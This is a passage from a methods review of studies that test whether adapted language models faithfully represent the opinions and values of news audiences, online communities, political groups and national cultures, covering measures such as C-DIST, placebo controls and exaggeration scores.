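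The researchers turned each survey question into a sentence with a gap, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The score for an answer was

score = probability of the word after adaptation / probability before adaptation

with the probabilities of close synonyms added in. Across questions and audiences, these scores had a correlation of 0.458 with the share of people who chose each answer. BERT's own probabilities, before adaptation, had a correlation of 0.274. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that each accounts for, which is about 21% after adaptation and 8% before. The news coverage clearly added information, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

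With the same coverage, a much older technique that only counts three-word sequences reached a correlation of 0.237, compared with BERT's 0.458, so BERT's ability to model language mattered. But BERT's correlation fell to 0.190 when the team scored only the exact answer word and left out the synonyms. Much of the success therefore depended on how the researchers read the answers out of the model.

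The fit also depended on how closely people followed the news. In the team's regression, which also took account of age, education, race and sex, the effect of the model's score on the predicted share of people was

effect = −0.204 + 0.523 × a

where a is the share of the audience following coronavirus news "very closely". If 40% did so, the effect is almost zero, while at 70% it is about 0.16. The −0.204 is too uncertain for anyone to trust the exact crossing point, but the increase with attention was statistically significant. It also makes sense, because the adapter contains only what the outlet published. Someone who glances at the headlines gets most opinions from elsewhere, perhaps from family or colleagues, and nothing in the training text reflects those conversations.

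A second test, on consumer confidence, shows another limit. The overall correlation between the models' scores and people's answers was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the wider economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. News coverage can persuade readers that the economy is in trouble, but it doesn't contain information about their individual incomes. A model trained on a church's sermons might also predict its members' views on public morality much better than how they run their households, so a developer should report the two kinds of question separately.

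### When the group disagrees with itself

Political parties publish their positions, so they are convenient for testing whether a model has learned an official line. Chalkidis and Brandl (2024), in *Llama meets EU*, fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat with LoRA on speeches by members of five political groups in the European Parliament. They asked each model about 22 statements from a voter guide for the 2019 European election. The guide's creators had recorded where the national parties stood on each statement, with supporting extracts from their programmes.

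The models for the Greens and for the far-right Identity and Democracy group matched the recorded positions well. The model for the European People's Party, a centre-right group, did not. Its training set was the largest, with about 25,500 speeches compared with 6,400 for the Greens, so more speeches would probably not have helped. Chalkidis and Brandl suspect the problem is that the People's Party covers a wide range of opinion. When they judged German parties' positions themselves, they agreed with the record 90% of the time for the Greens but only 75% for the Christian Democrats, who belong to the People's Party.

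Most cultures and large religions resemble the People's Party more than the Greens. Success with a small, disciplined movement is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for Indonesian Muslims or American Catholics. For groups like these, the developer would need to predict how widely members' opinions vary.

Chalkidis and Brandl also found that a model would sometimes tick "completely agree" and then write a justification for the opposite view, so they had to read the justifications by hand. For the left-wing group GUE/NGL, the justifications matched the party's positions but the ticked answers did not, so an automatic score would have missed what the model had learned.

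### Writing like a member

Many communities have no survey or published programme to test a model against, so researchers often compare the model's writing with the members' own. The most thorough example is *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2024; a different Chu from the media diet study). The team collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting and body image and used retweets to sort the users into six communities. One promotes eating disorders, another opposes them and criticises diet culture, and the rest discuss subjects such as the keto diet and weight-loss drugs.

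The team fine-tuned Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each community. For comparison, they gave the original model 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt, a much fairer baseline than giving it only the community's name. They also deleted any generated tweet whose wording was too similar to a real one.

To test authenticity, the researchers trained a classifier to guess which of the six communities a tweet came from. It correctly classified 74% of real tweets it had not seen before. On generated tweets, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was 0.53 for the fine-tuned models and 0.40 for the prompted one. In five communities, the fine-tuned models' tweets were also closer in meaning to the real ones than the prompted model's were. In the sixth, on weight-loss drugs, the distance was 1.99 after fine-tuning and 0.90 with prompting, a failure that an average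 over the six would have hidden.

**Tone and toxicity.** Software estimated how much anger, joy, fear and other emotions each set of tweets expressed, and how hostile the tweets were. The fine-tuned models were closer to most of the communities on both measures.

**Expert judgement.** An annotator who knew these communities compared 300 pairs of generated tweets, with one tweet from each method in every pair, and preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 (83%). The margin is large, but this was one person's judgement, and the criteria included slang and capitalisation as well as themes. Two experts then checked 360 real and generated tweets for harmful content and agreed on a category of harm for only 41. Across six communities and three sources of tweets, that averages about two tweets per combination, far too few to compare the methods within each community.

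The experts also agreed only moderately on whether a tweet was harmful at all, with a kappa of 0.453. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts per community compared model replies with real ones, and their agreement for a Reddit eating disorder community was 0.46 on a similar scale. When agreement is this low, a developer should use several experts and publish how often they disagreed.

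Together, these tests are reasonable evidence that the fine-tuned models write more like the communities than the prompted model does. But a model can get better at matching one aspect of a community's writing while getting worse at another. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted real users' replies in English, German and Luxembourgish. In settings with few language resources, fine-tuning made the replies more realistic in length and sentence structure but made their content worse.

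Text that a classifier can easily match to a community isn't necessarily realistic either. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five adapters on posts from Reddit's discussion forums, one for each of five ways of grouping users into communities. The adapter trained on users grouped by forum produced the most identifiable text, with an F1 score of 0.262, but scored only 0.079 on a measure of similarity to real text. The adapter trained on users grouped by what they wrote about produced the least identifiable text (0.132) but scored 0.205 on similarity. A developer who compared these two adapters only on identifiability would have chosen the less realistic one.

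### Questionnaires that no member answered

Chu and colleagues then gave their fine-tuned models a screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the team kept the most common answer. The model of the community that promotes eating disorders scored 45.0 on the main scale of concern about weight and shape, compared with 13.3 for the model of the community that opposes them. The researchers concluded that the method can identify communities at risk.

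The researchers never gave the questionnaire to the members, explaining that screening people in these communities would be impractical and possibly unethical. That is a fair reason, but it means the study has no separate measurement of what the members believe or do. The researchers note that the scores fit what they had observed of each community, but this agreement is partly circular because those observations came from the same kind of posts that had trained the models.

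The argument assumes that the models write like the members, and that a model which writes like the members will also answer a questionnaire as they would. The study has decent evidence for the first assumption, but the second remains untested. People posting for an audience joke, exaggerate, repeat slogans to show that they belong, and keep quiet about things they would admit in a confidential questionnaire. Someone might post enthusiastically about extreme dieting and eat normally, or the reverse. The majority vote also gives each community a single answer, so a health service could not use even a perfect model to estimate how many members were at risk.

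A developer working with a religion or a nation rarely has this excuse, because it is usually safe and possible to ask Buddhists or Peruvians about their values. *De-Biasing Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference abstract, outlines a better design. The project, which is still only a plan, would fine-tune models on tweets from particular Turkish ideological groups, then compare the simulated answers with results from the team's own survey.

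Other researchers have used GPT-4o to generate the missing survey. In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024), they gave it comments from eight Reddit forums about politics or dieting. GPT-4o generated questions and answers for fine-tuning one model per forum, and a multiple-choice survey with the answers that each forum would supposedly give. The researchers call these survey answers "semi-ground truths" and had people check them. But because GPT-4o generated both the training data and the survey answers, a fine-tuned model could score well by learning GPT-4o's misunderstanding of a forum, as the researchers acknowledge.

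Fine-tuning did not clearly outperform prompting even on these terms. For the political forums, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 chose the expected answer 60.2% of the time, while the original model scored 61.6% when told the forum's name. For the dieting forums, fine-tuning scored 69.2% and the same kind of prompt scored 65.8%. The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing 300 of the forum's comments, which scored only 21.7% on politics, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Llama had often replied to this prompt with irrelevant text, so beating it is weak evidence that fine-tuning works.

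Even a real survey may not cover the people in question. He, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Between the Tweets*, extended the party-tweet experiment to 20 Twitter communities that shared links to similar news sites. They had no survey of these communities, so they calculated each one's "true" rating of a politician or group as

rating = L × (average liberal rating) + (1 − L) × (average conservative rating)

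where L is the share of liberal tweets in the community and the averages come from the national survey. One community, with L = 0.66, often shared links to the Christian Post and to Task & Purpose, a military news site. Another, with L = 0.65, favoured the Miami Herald and local television stations. The formula makes their opinions almost identical on every item. A model that had learned what was distinctive about the first community would therefore lose marks for it.

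### Votes and reactions

Reddit users vote comments up or down, which gives researchers a record of approval without a survey. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 forums, ranging from r/AskHistorians to a forum about an online game. Half of the comments were in the top 5% of their forum by score, and the other half were in the bottom 70%. The models had to tell the two groups apart. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so guessing would score about 0.5.

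Fine-tuning helped considerably. Small language models fine-tuned with LoRA scored 0.64 to 0.65 from the comment alone, and 0.70 to 0.71 when they also saw the forum's description and the comment it replied to. The best prompted model, GPT-4o with the same context, scored 0.62. The highest score, 0.74, came from a classifier that cannot hold a conversation. With basic prompts, models missed over 80% of the comments that the forums valued. GPT-4o often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only insiders would understand. GPT-4o is now old, so a current model might do better, but these results are good evidence that training can teach a model local tastes that a description leaves out.

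Unlike posts, votes can reflect the views of readers who never write anything. But they are a noisy measure of values. Goyal and colleagues point out that early or prominent comments get more votes, and that people tend to vote for what is already popular. People may also upvote a comment because it is funny. The researchers left out comments between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which made the two groups easier to separate, so the scores would probably be lower on an ordinary page of comments.

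Reddit's public data also hides the number of votes. A comment with 10 votes for and 5 against has the same net score as one with 100 for and 95 against, but the first has 67% approval and the second 51%. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) estimated the missing counts statistically, so part of its ground truth is a model's output. It prompted 17 models to pick the comment a community would prefer, usually from about four options, and the best model was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which often have the greatest need for a dedicated model.

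Lin and Wei then fine-tuned a model on these community preferences and tested it on a survey benchmark, where it predicted individuals' answers better than prompting did. Most of the other studies lack a separate measurement of real people like this one. But the survey respondents were not the members of the Reddit communities, so the result can't establish that the model represents any of them.

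Reactions to events allow a more detailed test. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *HANDLE WITH CARE*, gathered comments from 207 Reddit forums on 2,166 news articles about the coronavirus in 2020. They prompted two Gemini models, which they had not fine-tuned, to comment on each article as a member of a given forum would. Another model labelled the attitude and tone of the real and simulated comments. Naming the forum in the prompt made the models much better at reproducing overall profiles, such as which forums were generally more negative.

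The improvement mostly disappeared on individual articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the forum's attitude 59% of the time without the forum's name and 63% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 63% to 62%. For reference, copying the attitude of the most upvoted real comment scored 68%, and picking a tone at random scored 40%.

A model can match how often a community is sarcastic and still get individual reactions wrong. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro when the prompt did not identify the forum. When the prompt gave the forum's name and description and told the model to reason step by step, its figure fell to 22%. But the share of its comments that matched the tone of a real reaction to the same article also fell, from 36% to 31%. The match in tone improved for 71 forums and worsened for 103.

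These models were only prompted, so a fine-tuned model might do better. To run the same test on one, a developer could take a hundred news stories that a religious community discussed, have the model react to each, and report how well its reactions match the community's on each story and in overall mood.

### Keeping the answers out of the training text

Predicting a survey result is only impressive if the model could not have read that result. Jiang and colleagues were careful to use no tweets from after 10 April 2020, the day the survey began, and GPT-2's original training data ended in 2017. One small gap remained because they identified Democrats and Republicans by the politicians users followed in February 2022, almost two years later. Anyone who changed sides in between would be in the wrong training set.

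The speeches Chalkidis and Brandl used for training run to 2023, four years after the voter guide. Their models could therefore have learned positions that the parties adopted after the guide, or learned from speeches in which members defended positions the guide had already recorded. Goyal and colleagues did not split the comments they used by date, and the Gemini models had probably been trained on a lot of text about the pandemic before they commented on pandemic news.

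A cut-off date for the fine-tuning text is no longer enough, because a current base model's training data may already include the survey's results. The safest outside measurement is one that was still unpublished when the base model's training ended. Researchers who train on surveys can apply a similar rule. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains on data from one American survey through 2021 and tests on the 2022 wave. If no suitable new survey exists, the base model's score before fine-tuning gives at least a rough idea of how much relevant information it already contained.

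### People who post and people who belong

All of these models learn from people who post, and researchers usually narrow that group further. Jiang and colleagues started with 1.07 million active American Twitter users and kept the roughly 255,000 (24%) who followed several politicians from one party and none from the other. The survey average included anyone who identified with a party, so it covered Democrats whom the training data left out because they followed no politicians or also followed a Republican senator.

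Other filters have a similar effect. Ghaffari and colleagues kept only users with at least ten comments across two or more forums. Chu and colleagues kept the tweets that were most predictable to another language model, which removes gibberish but may also remove dialect and unusual opinions.

Prolific members also dominate the text, as they do in a religion's writings. In the Twitter data that He and colleagues used for their 20 communities, about 89,000 liberals wrote 19 million tweets and 45,000 conservatives wrote 22 million. Liberals were 66% of the people but wrote 46% of the tweets. Suppose liberals give a politician an average rating of 80 out of 100 and conservatives give 20. The average rating is about 60 if each person counts equally, but 48 if each tweet does. The weighting used in an audit of training texts would correct this imbalance, but it would not account for members who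 never post.

A developer could find out how much those members matter by surveying the whole community and asking each respondent whether they post. Suppose 10% of members post, and 80% of those support some reform, while only 40% of the silent members do. Support in the community is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44%. A model that had learned perfectly from the posts would estimate support at 80%, which is right for the members who post but 36 points too high for the community.

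## Whether adaptation captures one culture in particular

A model trained on Korean data can improve on a Korean test without learning anything specifically Korean. It may have learned to pick one of the permitted answers instead of rambling, or learned how people anywhere tend to fill in surveys. In that case, Greek or Brazilian data might have worked just as well. Cao and colleagues exposed this problem by naming the wrong country in the prompt. A developer who trains a separate adapter for each culture can run a stricter check by swapping the adapters between cultures.

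### The cross-test

In a cross-test, the researcher runs every culture's adapter on every culture's test and puts the scores in a grid, with a row for each adapter and a column for each test. If the adapters have specialised, each culture's adapter gets the best score on its own culture's test, so the best score in each column is on the diagonal.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, summarise the grid in one number, which they call C-DIST (for cultural distinctiveness):

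C-DIST = (1/n) × Σⱼ (Mⱼⱼ / maxᵢ Mᵢⱼ)

Here n is the number of cultures and Mᵢⱼ is the score of culture i's adapter on culture j's test. The formula divides the score of each culture's own adapter by the best score that any adapter achieved on the same test, then averages the results. Suppose there are only two cultures:

| | Korean test | Greek test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean adapter | 40 | 30 |
| Greek adapter | 50 | 60 |

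The Korean adapter scores 40 on the Korean test, where the best adapter scores 50, so its ratio is 0.8. The Greek adapter has the best score on the Greek test, 60, so its ratio is 1. C-DIST is the average of these ratios, 0.9. It reaches 1.0 when no adapter does better on a culture's test than that culture's own adapter.

### Ten cultures and one survey

Adilazuarda and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for ten cultures on answers from the WVS. They defined the cultures by language and region, so Iraq and Jordan stood for Arab culture, and Argentina and Mexico for Spanish-speaking culture. They then tested whether the adapted models could identify offensive text, using 68,607 texts from 59 existing datasets. The models were therefore trained on data about values but tested on a social norm in use.

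For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B (trained to follow users' requests), C-DIST was 0.76, meaning that a culture's own adapter scored on average 24% below the best adapter for that culture's test. The grid had no visible diagonal.

Training made the models better at giving usable answers. The share of invalid replies, such as nonsense or text that ignored the question, fell from 20.1% to 14.7% for base Llama, from 21.2% to 10.8% for instruction-tuned Llama, and to zero for Gemma and Qwen. Base Llama's average F1 score on offensiveness rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, which the researchers attribute largely to better instruction-following. Instruction-tuned Llama's score fell from 30.0% to 28.0% even though it gave about half as many invalid replies, so its judgements probably got worse.

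The adapters also changed the models' scores on MMLU, an academic exam that training on Turkish or Bengali values should not affect. The base version of Llama scored 35.1% before training, 19.7% with the Turkish adapter and 48.7% with the Bengali one. These differences more likely come from a change in how the model answers multiple-choice questions than from the WVS data adding or removing academic knowledge.

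The team then supplemented the survey data with Wikipedia articles about each culture and with NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday etiquette in different countries. Each story has a verdict on whether somebody behaved acceptably. The table shows C-DIST for the three instruction-tuned models.

| Training data | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey only | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
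| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Only the NormAd narratives "consistently improve cultural distinctiveness", although the paper's abstract makes this claim about such narratives in general. Wikipedia made little difference, and combining all three sources was no better than the survey alone for Llama and clearly worse for Gemma and Qwen. With NormAd, Llama's offensiveness score also rose from 29.6% to 40.9%, while Gemma's and Qwen's barely changed.

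Factual scores varied even more. Gemma scored 45.3% on MMLU after training on the survey alone, 64.9% after training on all three sources, and 8.1% after training on NormAd alone. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the 8.1% score probably reflects a failure to answer properly rather than lost knowledge.

### Why a perfect C-DIST can mean nothing

If a developer trains ten adapters and all ten turn out identical, they all get the same score on the Korean test, so the Korean adapter ties for best and gets 1 in that column. The same happens in every other column, so C-DIST is a perfect 1.0 even though none of the adapters is distinctive.

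This makes Qwen's 0.92 hard to interpret. Its adapters may have specialised well, or they may have changed the model so little that all ten behave much alike. NormAd's effect on Llama is ambiguous for a similar reason. Judging whether behaviour is acceptable is close to judging whether a text is offensive, so training on NormAd may have made every adapter better at the task, and adapters that are all competent tend to have similar scores. C-DIST alone can't establish that the adapters specialised, but some of its rise is probably due to specialisation, since the team's charts of the adapters' ranks show a stronger diagonal with NormAd.

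The simplest remedy is to report the margin as well:

margin for culture j = own adapter's score − best score of any other adapter

In the two-culture example, the margin is −10 for Korean and +30 for Greek. For identical adapters, it is 0 for every culture. The developer should also include a row for the model with no adapter, because an adapter could outscore all the others and still score below that model.

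Another check is to shuffle the culture labels on the adapters and recalculate C-DIST. Swapping the labels in the example gives (50/50 + 30/60)/2 = 0.75, which is lower than the 0.9 from the true labels, so the labels carry some information. Identical adapters score 1.0 however the labels are arranged. Two cultures allow only one swap, but ten allow about 3.6 million arrangements, enough to estimate how often random labels would score as high as the true ones.

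An adapter can also get the top score in a column because it is better at everything. In the example, the Greek adapter beats the Korean one on both tests, perhaps because its training data was cleaner. But each adapter scores 10 points higher on the test for its own culture than on the other test, which suggests that it has learned something about that culture. Counting wins would miss this for the Korean adapter.

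These calculations help only if the correct answers on the tests depend on the culture. A tweet that is just a crude insult is offensive in both Seoul and Athens, and knowing about Korean family values won't help a model classify it. So the weak diagonal for the survey-trained Llama adapters may mean that they learned little about particular cultures, or that offensiveness was a poor test of what they learned. A better cross-test would use only questions on which surveys show that the cultures differ.

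### Placebo controls

Medical trials give some patients a sugar pill because people often improve after any treatment. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to prompts. They prompted four general models, without fine-tuning them, using culturally sensitive cues, like a person's country, and cues that should not matter, like a house number. They tested both kinds of cue on two datasets that were supposed to depend on culture and two that were not (MMLU and a set of ethics questions).

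Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo changed their answers significantly in response to both kinds of cue on both kinds of dataset, and only GPT-4 was steady. If an irrelevant detail changes a model's answers as much as the word "Korean" does, the effect of "Korean" is no evidence that the model encodes any knowledge of Korea.

In the June 2024 version of their paper, Mukherjee and colleagues doubted that cultural prompting was a sound way to detect bias or align models. The version published that November limits that doubt to models that arbitrary cues can easily sway. It also reports that a fair number of questions in the supposedly neutral datasets were culturally sensitive. Some of the apparent placebo effect on those datasets may therefore have another explanation. The models tested are all old now, so the experiment's lasting contribution is its control.

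*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) prompted GPT-4o and Claude to rate texts, adding either demographic details or irrelevant ones to the prompts. Some irrelevant details changed the ratings more than demographic ones did, but in no consistent direction, while the effects of demographic details were more systematic. A placebo comparison should therefore examine the direction of the changes as well as their size.

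A placebo for fine-tuning is to train the model on something irrelevant in the same format. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, did this with their method CLCA, which trains small models on simulated social life. A large Llama model played both sides of conversations in settings adapted to a country. For example, a bar in London became a teahouse in Suzhou. A model then labelled what each speaker intended and whether it was expected in that culture. The team fine-tuned the smaller models with LoRA on both the conversations and the labels.

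They tested the result on 44 WVS questions about social values and norms, asking each model to answer as 1,000 real respondents from each of Britain, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. For the controls, they replaced the conversations with maths problems, either single questions or longer exchanges. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the KL divergence between the model's answers and people's (lower is better) and the share of individual answers the model got right.

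| Training data | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Single maths questions | 0.590 | 32.9% |
| Maths conversations | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Social conversations and intentions | 0.511 | 39.7% |

For Llama, maths conversations produced about a fifth of the improvement in KL divergence that social ones did. Most of the gain therefore came from the content, which is a good result for the method. But Llama improved more than any other model. Mistral's gain was only 0.005, less than Llama got from maths, and the largest Qwen model got slightly worse.

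Information from the test also leaked into the training data. To generate the conversations, Liu and colleagues gave the large model information about each culture from the Inglehart-Welzel map, which summarizes WVS answers. The small models may therefore have learned some of the survey's findings from those conversations.

A maths placebo rules out that any training would have helped, but not that social conversations from any country would have helped. To test the second possibility, a developer has to train the model on Chinese conversations alone and check whether it improves more on Chinese answers than on Mexican ones.

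### Six Indian models and six general ones

*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six models made for India with six general ones, and tested values separately from practices.

For values, they placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel map. With default prompts, the United States was closer to India than any of the Indian models was. They also used 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans differ, and calculated how far each model leaned one way:

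lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

Similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. A lean of +1 means the model answers exactly as Indians do, and −1 exactly as Americans do. If the two countries have a similarity of 0.5, and a model scores 0.55 with India and 0.65 with the United States, its lean is (0.55 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.5) = −0.2. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, had an average lean of −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral, the general model its developers started from. No Indian model leaned significantly towards India with default prompts. When the team asked the questions in Hindi, two did, but only by 0.07 and 0.04.

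Sarvam-M leans towards Americans but doesn't match their spread of answers. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians said it would be very bad. Sarvam-M gave that answer 98% of the time. It showed almost none of the disagreement found among Americans, so part of its lean towards them may come from its answers being too one-sided.

For practices, the team used 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones. All twelve models did better on the American questions, but those questions may have been easier, so comparing each Indian model with the general model it was built on is more informative.

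| General model → Indian model | Indian questions | American questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta's score on Indian customs rose. The paper reports all the changes on Indian questions as statistically significant, but with 46 questions, a change of two or three percentage points amounts to about one question. Such small changes seem to reach significance only because the test treats each question's 120 repetitions as separate evidence. Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta are best described as unchanged on Indian customs, and Gajendra as worse.

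Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on subjects such as their favourite festival, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models' suggestions made the writing more Western or more exotic. So the Indian model had no clear advantage in values, knowledge of practices or ordinary use. Three of the Indian models are built on Llama 2 or the first Gemma, which are now old, and newer ones may do better. But training a model on a country's languages is not enough to support a claim that it represents the country's values.

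### Sri Lankan values and valid answers

The Sri Lankan project looks more successful at first. Muthugala and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions, each with two statements about a situation. The model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. Accuracy rose sharply for the Qwen models, but so did the share of valid answers. The last column below shows accuracy among valid answers, assuming the reported accuracy counted invalid ones as wrong.

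| Model and training method | Overall accuracy | Invalid answers | Accuracy when valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, full fine-tuning | 61.0% → 86.3% | 18.2% → 0% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0% → 79.0% | 18.2% → 0.7% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 13.8% → 1.2% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 0.1% → 0.1% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

The 9B model gained nine points overall, but its accuracy among valid answers did not improve, so it had apparently learned to answer in the right format. The fully fine-tuned 4B model also gave better answers, which accounted for a little under half of its gain. This split is approximate because the questions that initially produced invalid answers may have been harder than the rest.

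Aya already answered in the right format before fine-tuning, and it got much worse afterward, especially in Sinhala, where its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 40.8%. It still did well at writing explanations of Sri Lankan values, which is what the training data contained. The researchers suspect that learning to explain values did not help Aya choose labels, and that it needed different training settings.

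Even the better answers may not reflect anything specifically Sri Lankan. The training mix included 50,000 general Sinhala instructions, which could have improved the models' Sinhala without teaching them any values. The 40 values include health, determination and generosity, which most societies would endorse. Gemma-4-31B, a general model with no special Sri Lankan training, scored 95.3%, well above every adapted model. About half of the test came from an existing Sinhala exam benchmark, so the test may measure knowledge as well as values. Training the same models on Thai or Kenyan news in the same format, with the same Sinhala instructions, would show how much of the improvement was specific to Sri Lanka.

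### An adapter that helped the wrong country

A small study from September 2026 comes close to a cross-test of values. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on one WVS question, "How important is God in your life?" They asked each model to answer as 63 groups from the United States, Slovakia and China, defined by sex, age and education. Slovakia stood in for Poland, which the 2017 to 2022 WVS wave didn't cover. No model did best on its home population, or on Slovakia's in the case of the Polish model, and the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worst on the Chinese groups.

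For each of two models, the researchers then chose the five groups it had portrayed worst and fine-tuned it with LoRA on those groups' most common answers to questions unrelated to religion. The Polish model, Bielik, trained on five American groups, and Qwen on five Chinese ones. The table shows the average change in Wasserstein distance from real people's answers, so a negative number is an improvement.

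| Tested on | Bielik, trained on Americans | Qwen, trained on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in the training data | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

(For Qwen, "other Americans" means all the American groups, and for Bielik, "other Chinese" means all the Chinese ones.)

The results for other groups cast doubt on Czolgowski and Iyasele's interpretation that Bielik learned something about American religion from Americans' views on politics and family. The five American groups alone would support that interpretation, but the adapter improved results for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups and only half of the other American ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average answer is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China, so an adapter that simply raised every answer would improve results for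 Slovaks and worsen them for the Chinese, as this one did.

Qwen's results support the same conclusion. Its adapter was trained on one of the least religious populations in the survey, yet it raised the model's answers about God, bringing them closer to Americans'. The two adapters were trained on different nations but apparently moved the answers in the same direction. They may have learned to choose higher numbers from the training questions, but this is a guess, and one survey question isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

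The average over all groups outside the training data hid most of this. Improvements in one country offset harm in another, so neither model's average changed significantly. Anyone who runs a cross-test should therefore publish the whole grid.

### Whether models know which cultures are alike

Cultures resemble some others more closely than the rest. A Korean adapter that did slightly better on Korean tests than on any others, but equally badly on Japanese and Brazilian ones, would have missed that Korean culture is closer to Japan's than to Brazil's. An adapter's scores on other countries' tests can therefore be informative too, if the researcher compares them with how similar people's answers are across those countries.

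*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), studied this kind of pattern in eight general models, without adapting them to any culture. Its nine subjects, including food, religion, holidays and currency, cover knowledge and practices, not the values that surveys measure. According to MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), the researchers asked each model the same question about 170 countries, recorded the probability of every possible answer, and calculated how similar the countries' answers were.

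Two numbers summarize the resulting map of similarities. The effective rank measures roughly how many distinct patterns there are, and the spectral gap ratio measures how much the countries agree. Currency has many patterns and little agreement because most countries have their own. Religion has few patterns because a handful of faiths predominate, but the countries form separate blocs. Food has many patterns, and neighbouring countries share staples and dishes.

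All eight models treated food, like currency, as unique to each country. The researchers think the models had learned national dishes as isolated labels. Size didn't help much, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

The human standard was fairly weak. Eighty people from 16 regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries, so the ranking reflects their beliefs about variation rather than the variation itself. But the measure had some practical value. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models that had scored well on it asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes than Gemma, which does well on older tests of cultural facts. Volunteers who read a sample of the conversations still found the recipes repetitive, according to MBZUAI.

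For values, a developer could run a similar check with existing survey data. For each pair of countries, the developer would measure the distance between people's answers and the distance between the two adapters' answers, then check whether countries whose people answer similarly also have adapters that answer similarly. Identical adapters would fail this test because the distance between them is always zero, and adapters that differ only by chance would fail too.

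## Telling a faithful portrait from a stereotype

A Catholic adapter that brings up the rosary in every reply is easy to recognise as Catholic, which a developer might mistake for success. An adapter that never mentions religion would be no more faithful, because groups do differ. For example, support for allowing birth control is 18 points lower among US Catholics who attend Mass weekly than among those who attend less often. A faithful model would show a gap of about that size, rather than widening it to 75 points or giving both groups the same figure.

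Even a model that gets the gap right can stereotype individuals by attributing their group's usual view to all of them. To recognise a stereotype, a developer needs to know what members think and how much they disagree, which the model's output alone cannot show.

A poor portrait may exaggerate what sets the group apart, describe the group as outsiders do, or make its members seem more alike than they are. A model can have one of these faults without the others, so each needs its own test.

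### Exaggeration

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) devised one of the first tests for caricature in free text. They prompted GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, to write forum posts and interview answers as people of various races, genders, ages and political views. To test how it portrayed a nonbinary person writing about health, for example, they used three sets of 100 texts. GPT-4 wrote the first set about health as a nonbinary person, the second about health as just "a person" (the default persona), and the third as a nonbinary person with no topic given (the default topic).

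The test first checks whether the persona changes the text. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then learns from 80% of the texts to tell the nonbinary person's posts about health from the default person's. Its accuracy on the remaining 20% is the individuation score. If it does no better than chance, the portrayal can't be a caricature, because the classifier can't distinguish it from the default.

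A high individuation score isn't a fault in itself, since real nonbinary people may also write distinctively about health. The next step is to find the words that are unusually common in the texts with no topic, compared with the default person's texts about health, and the words for which the reverse is true. From the sentences containing these words, the researchers construct an axis that runs from the topic to the persona. They measure how closely each set of texts aligns with this axis, using cosine similarity, and put the results on a common scale:

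exaggeration = (simulation − default persona) / (default topic − default persona)

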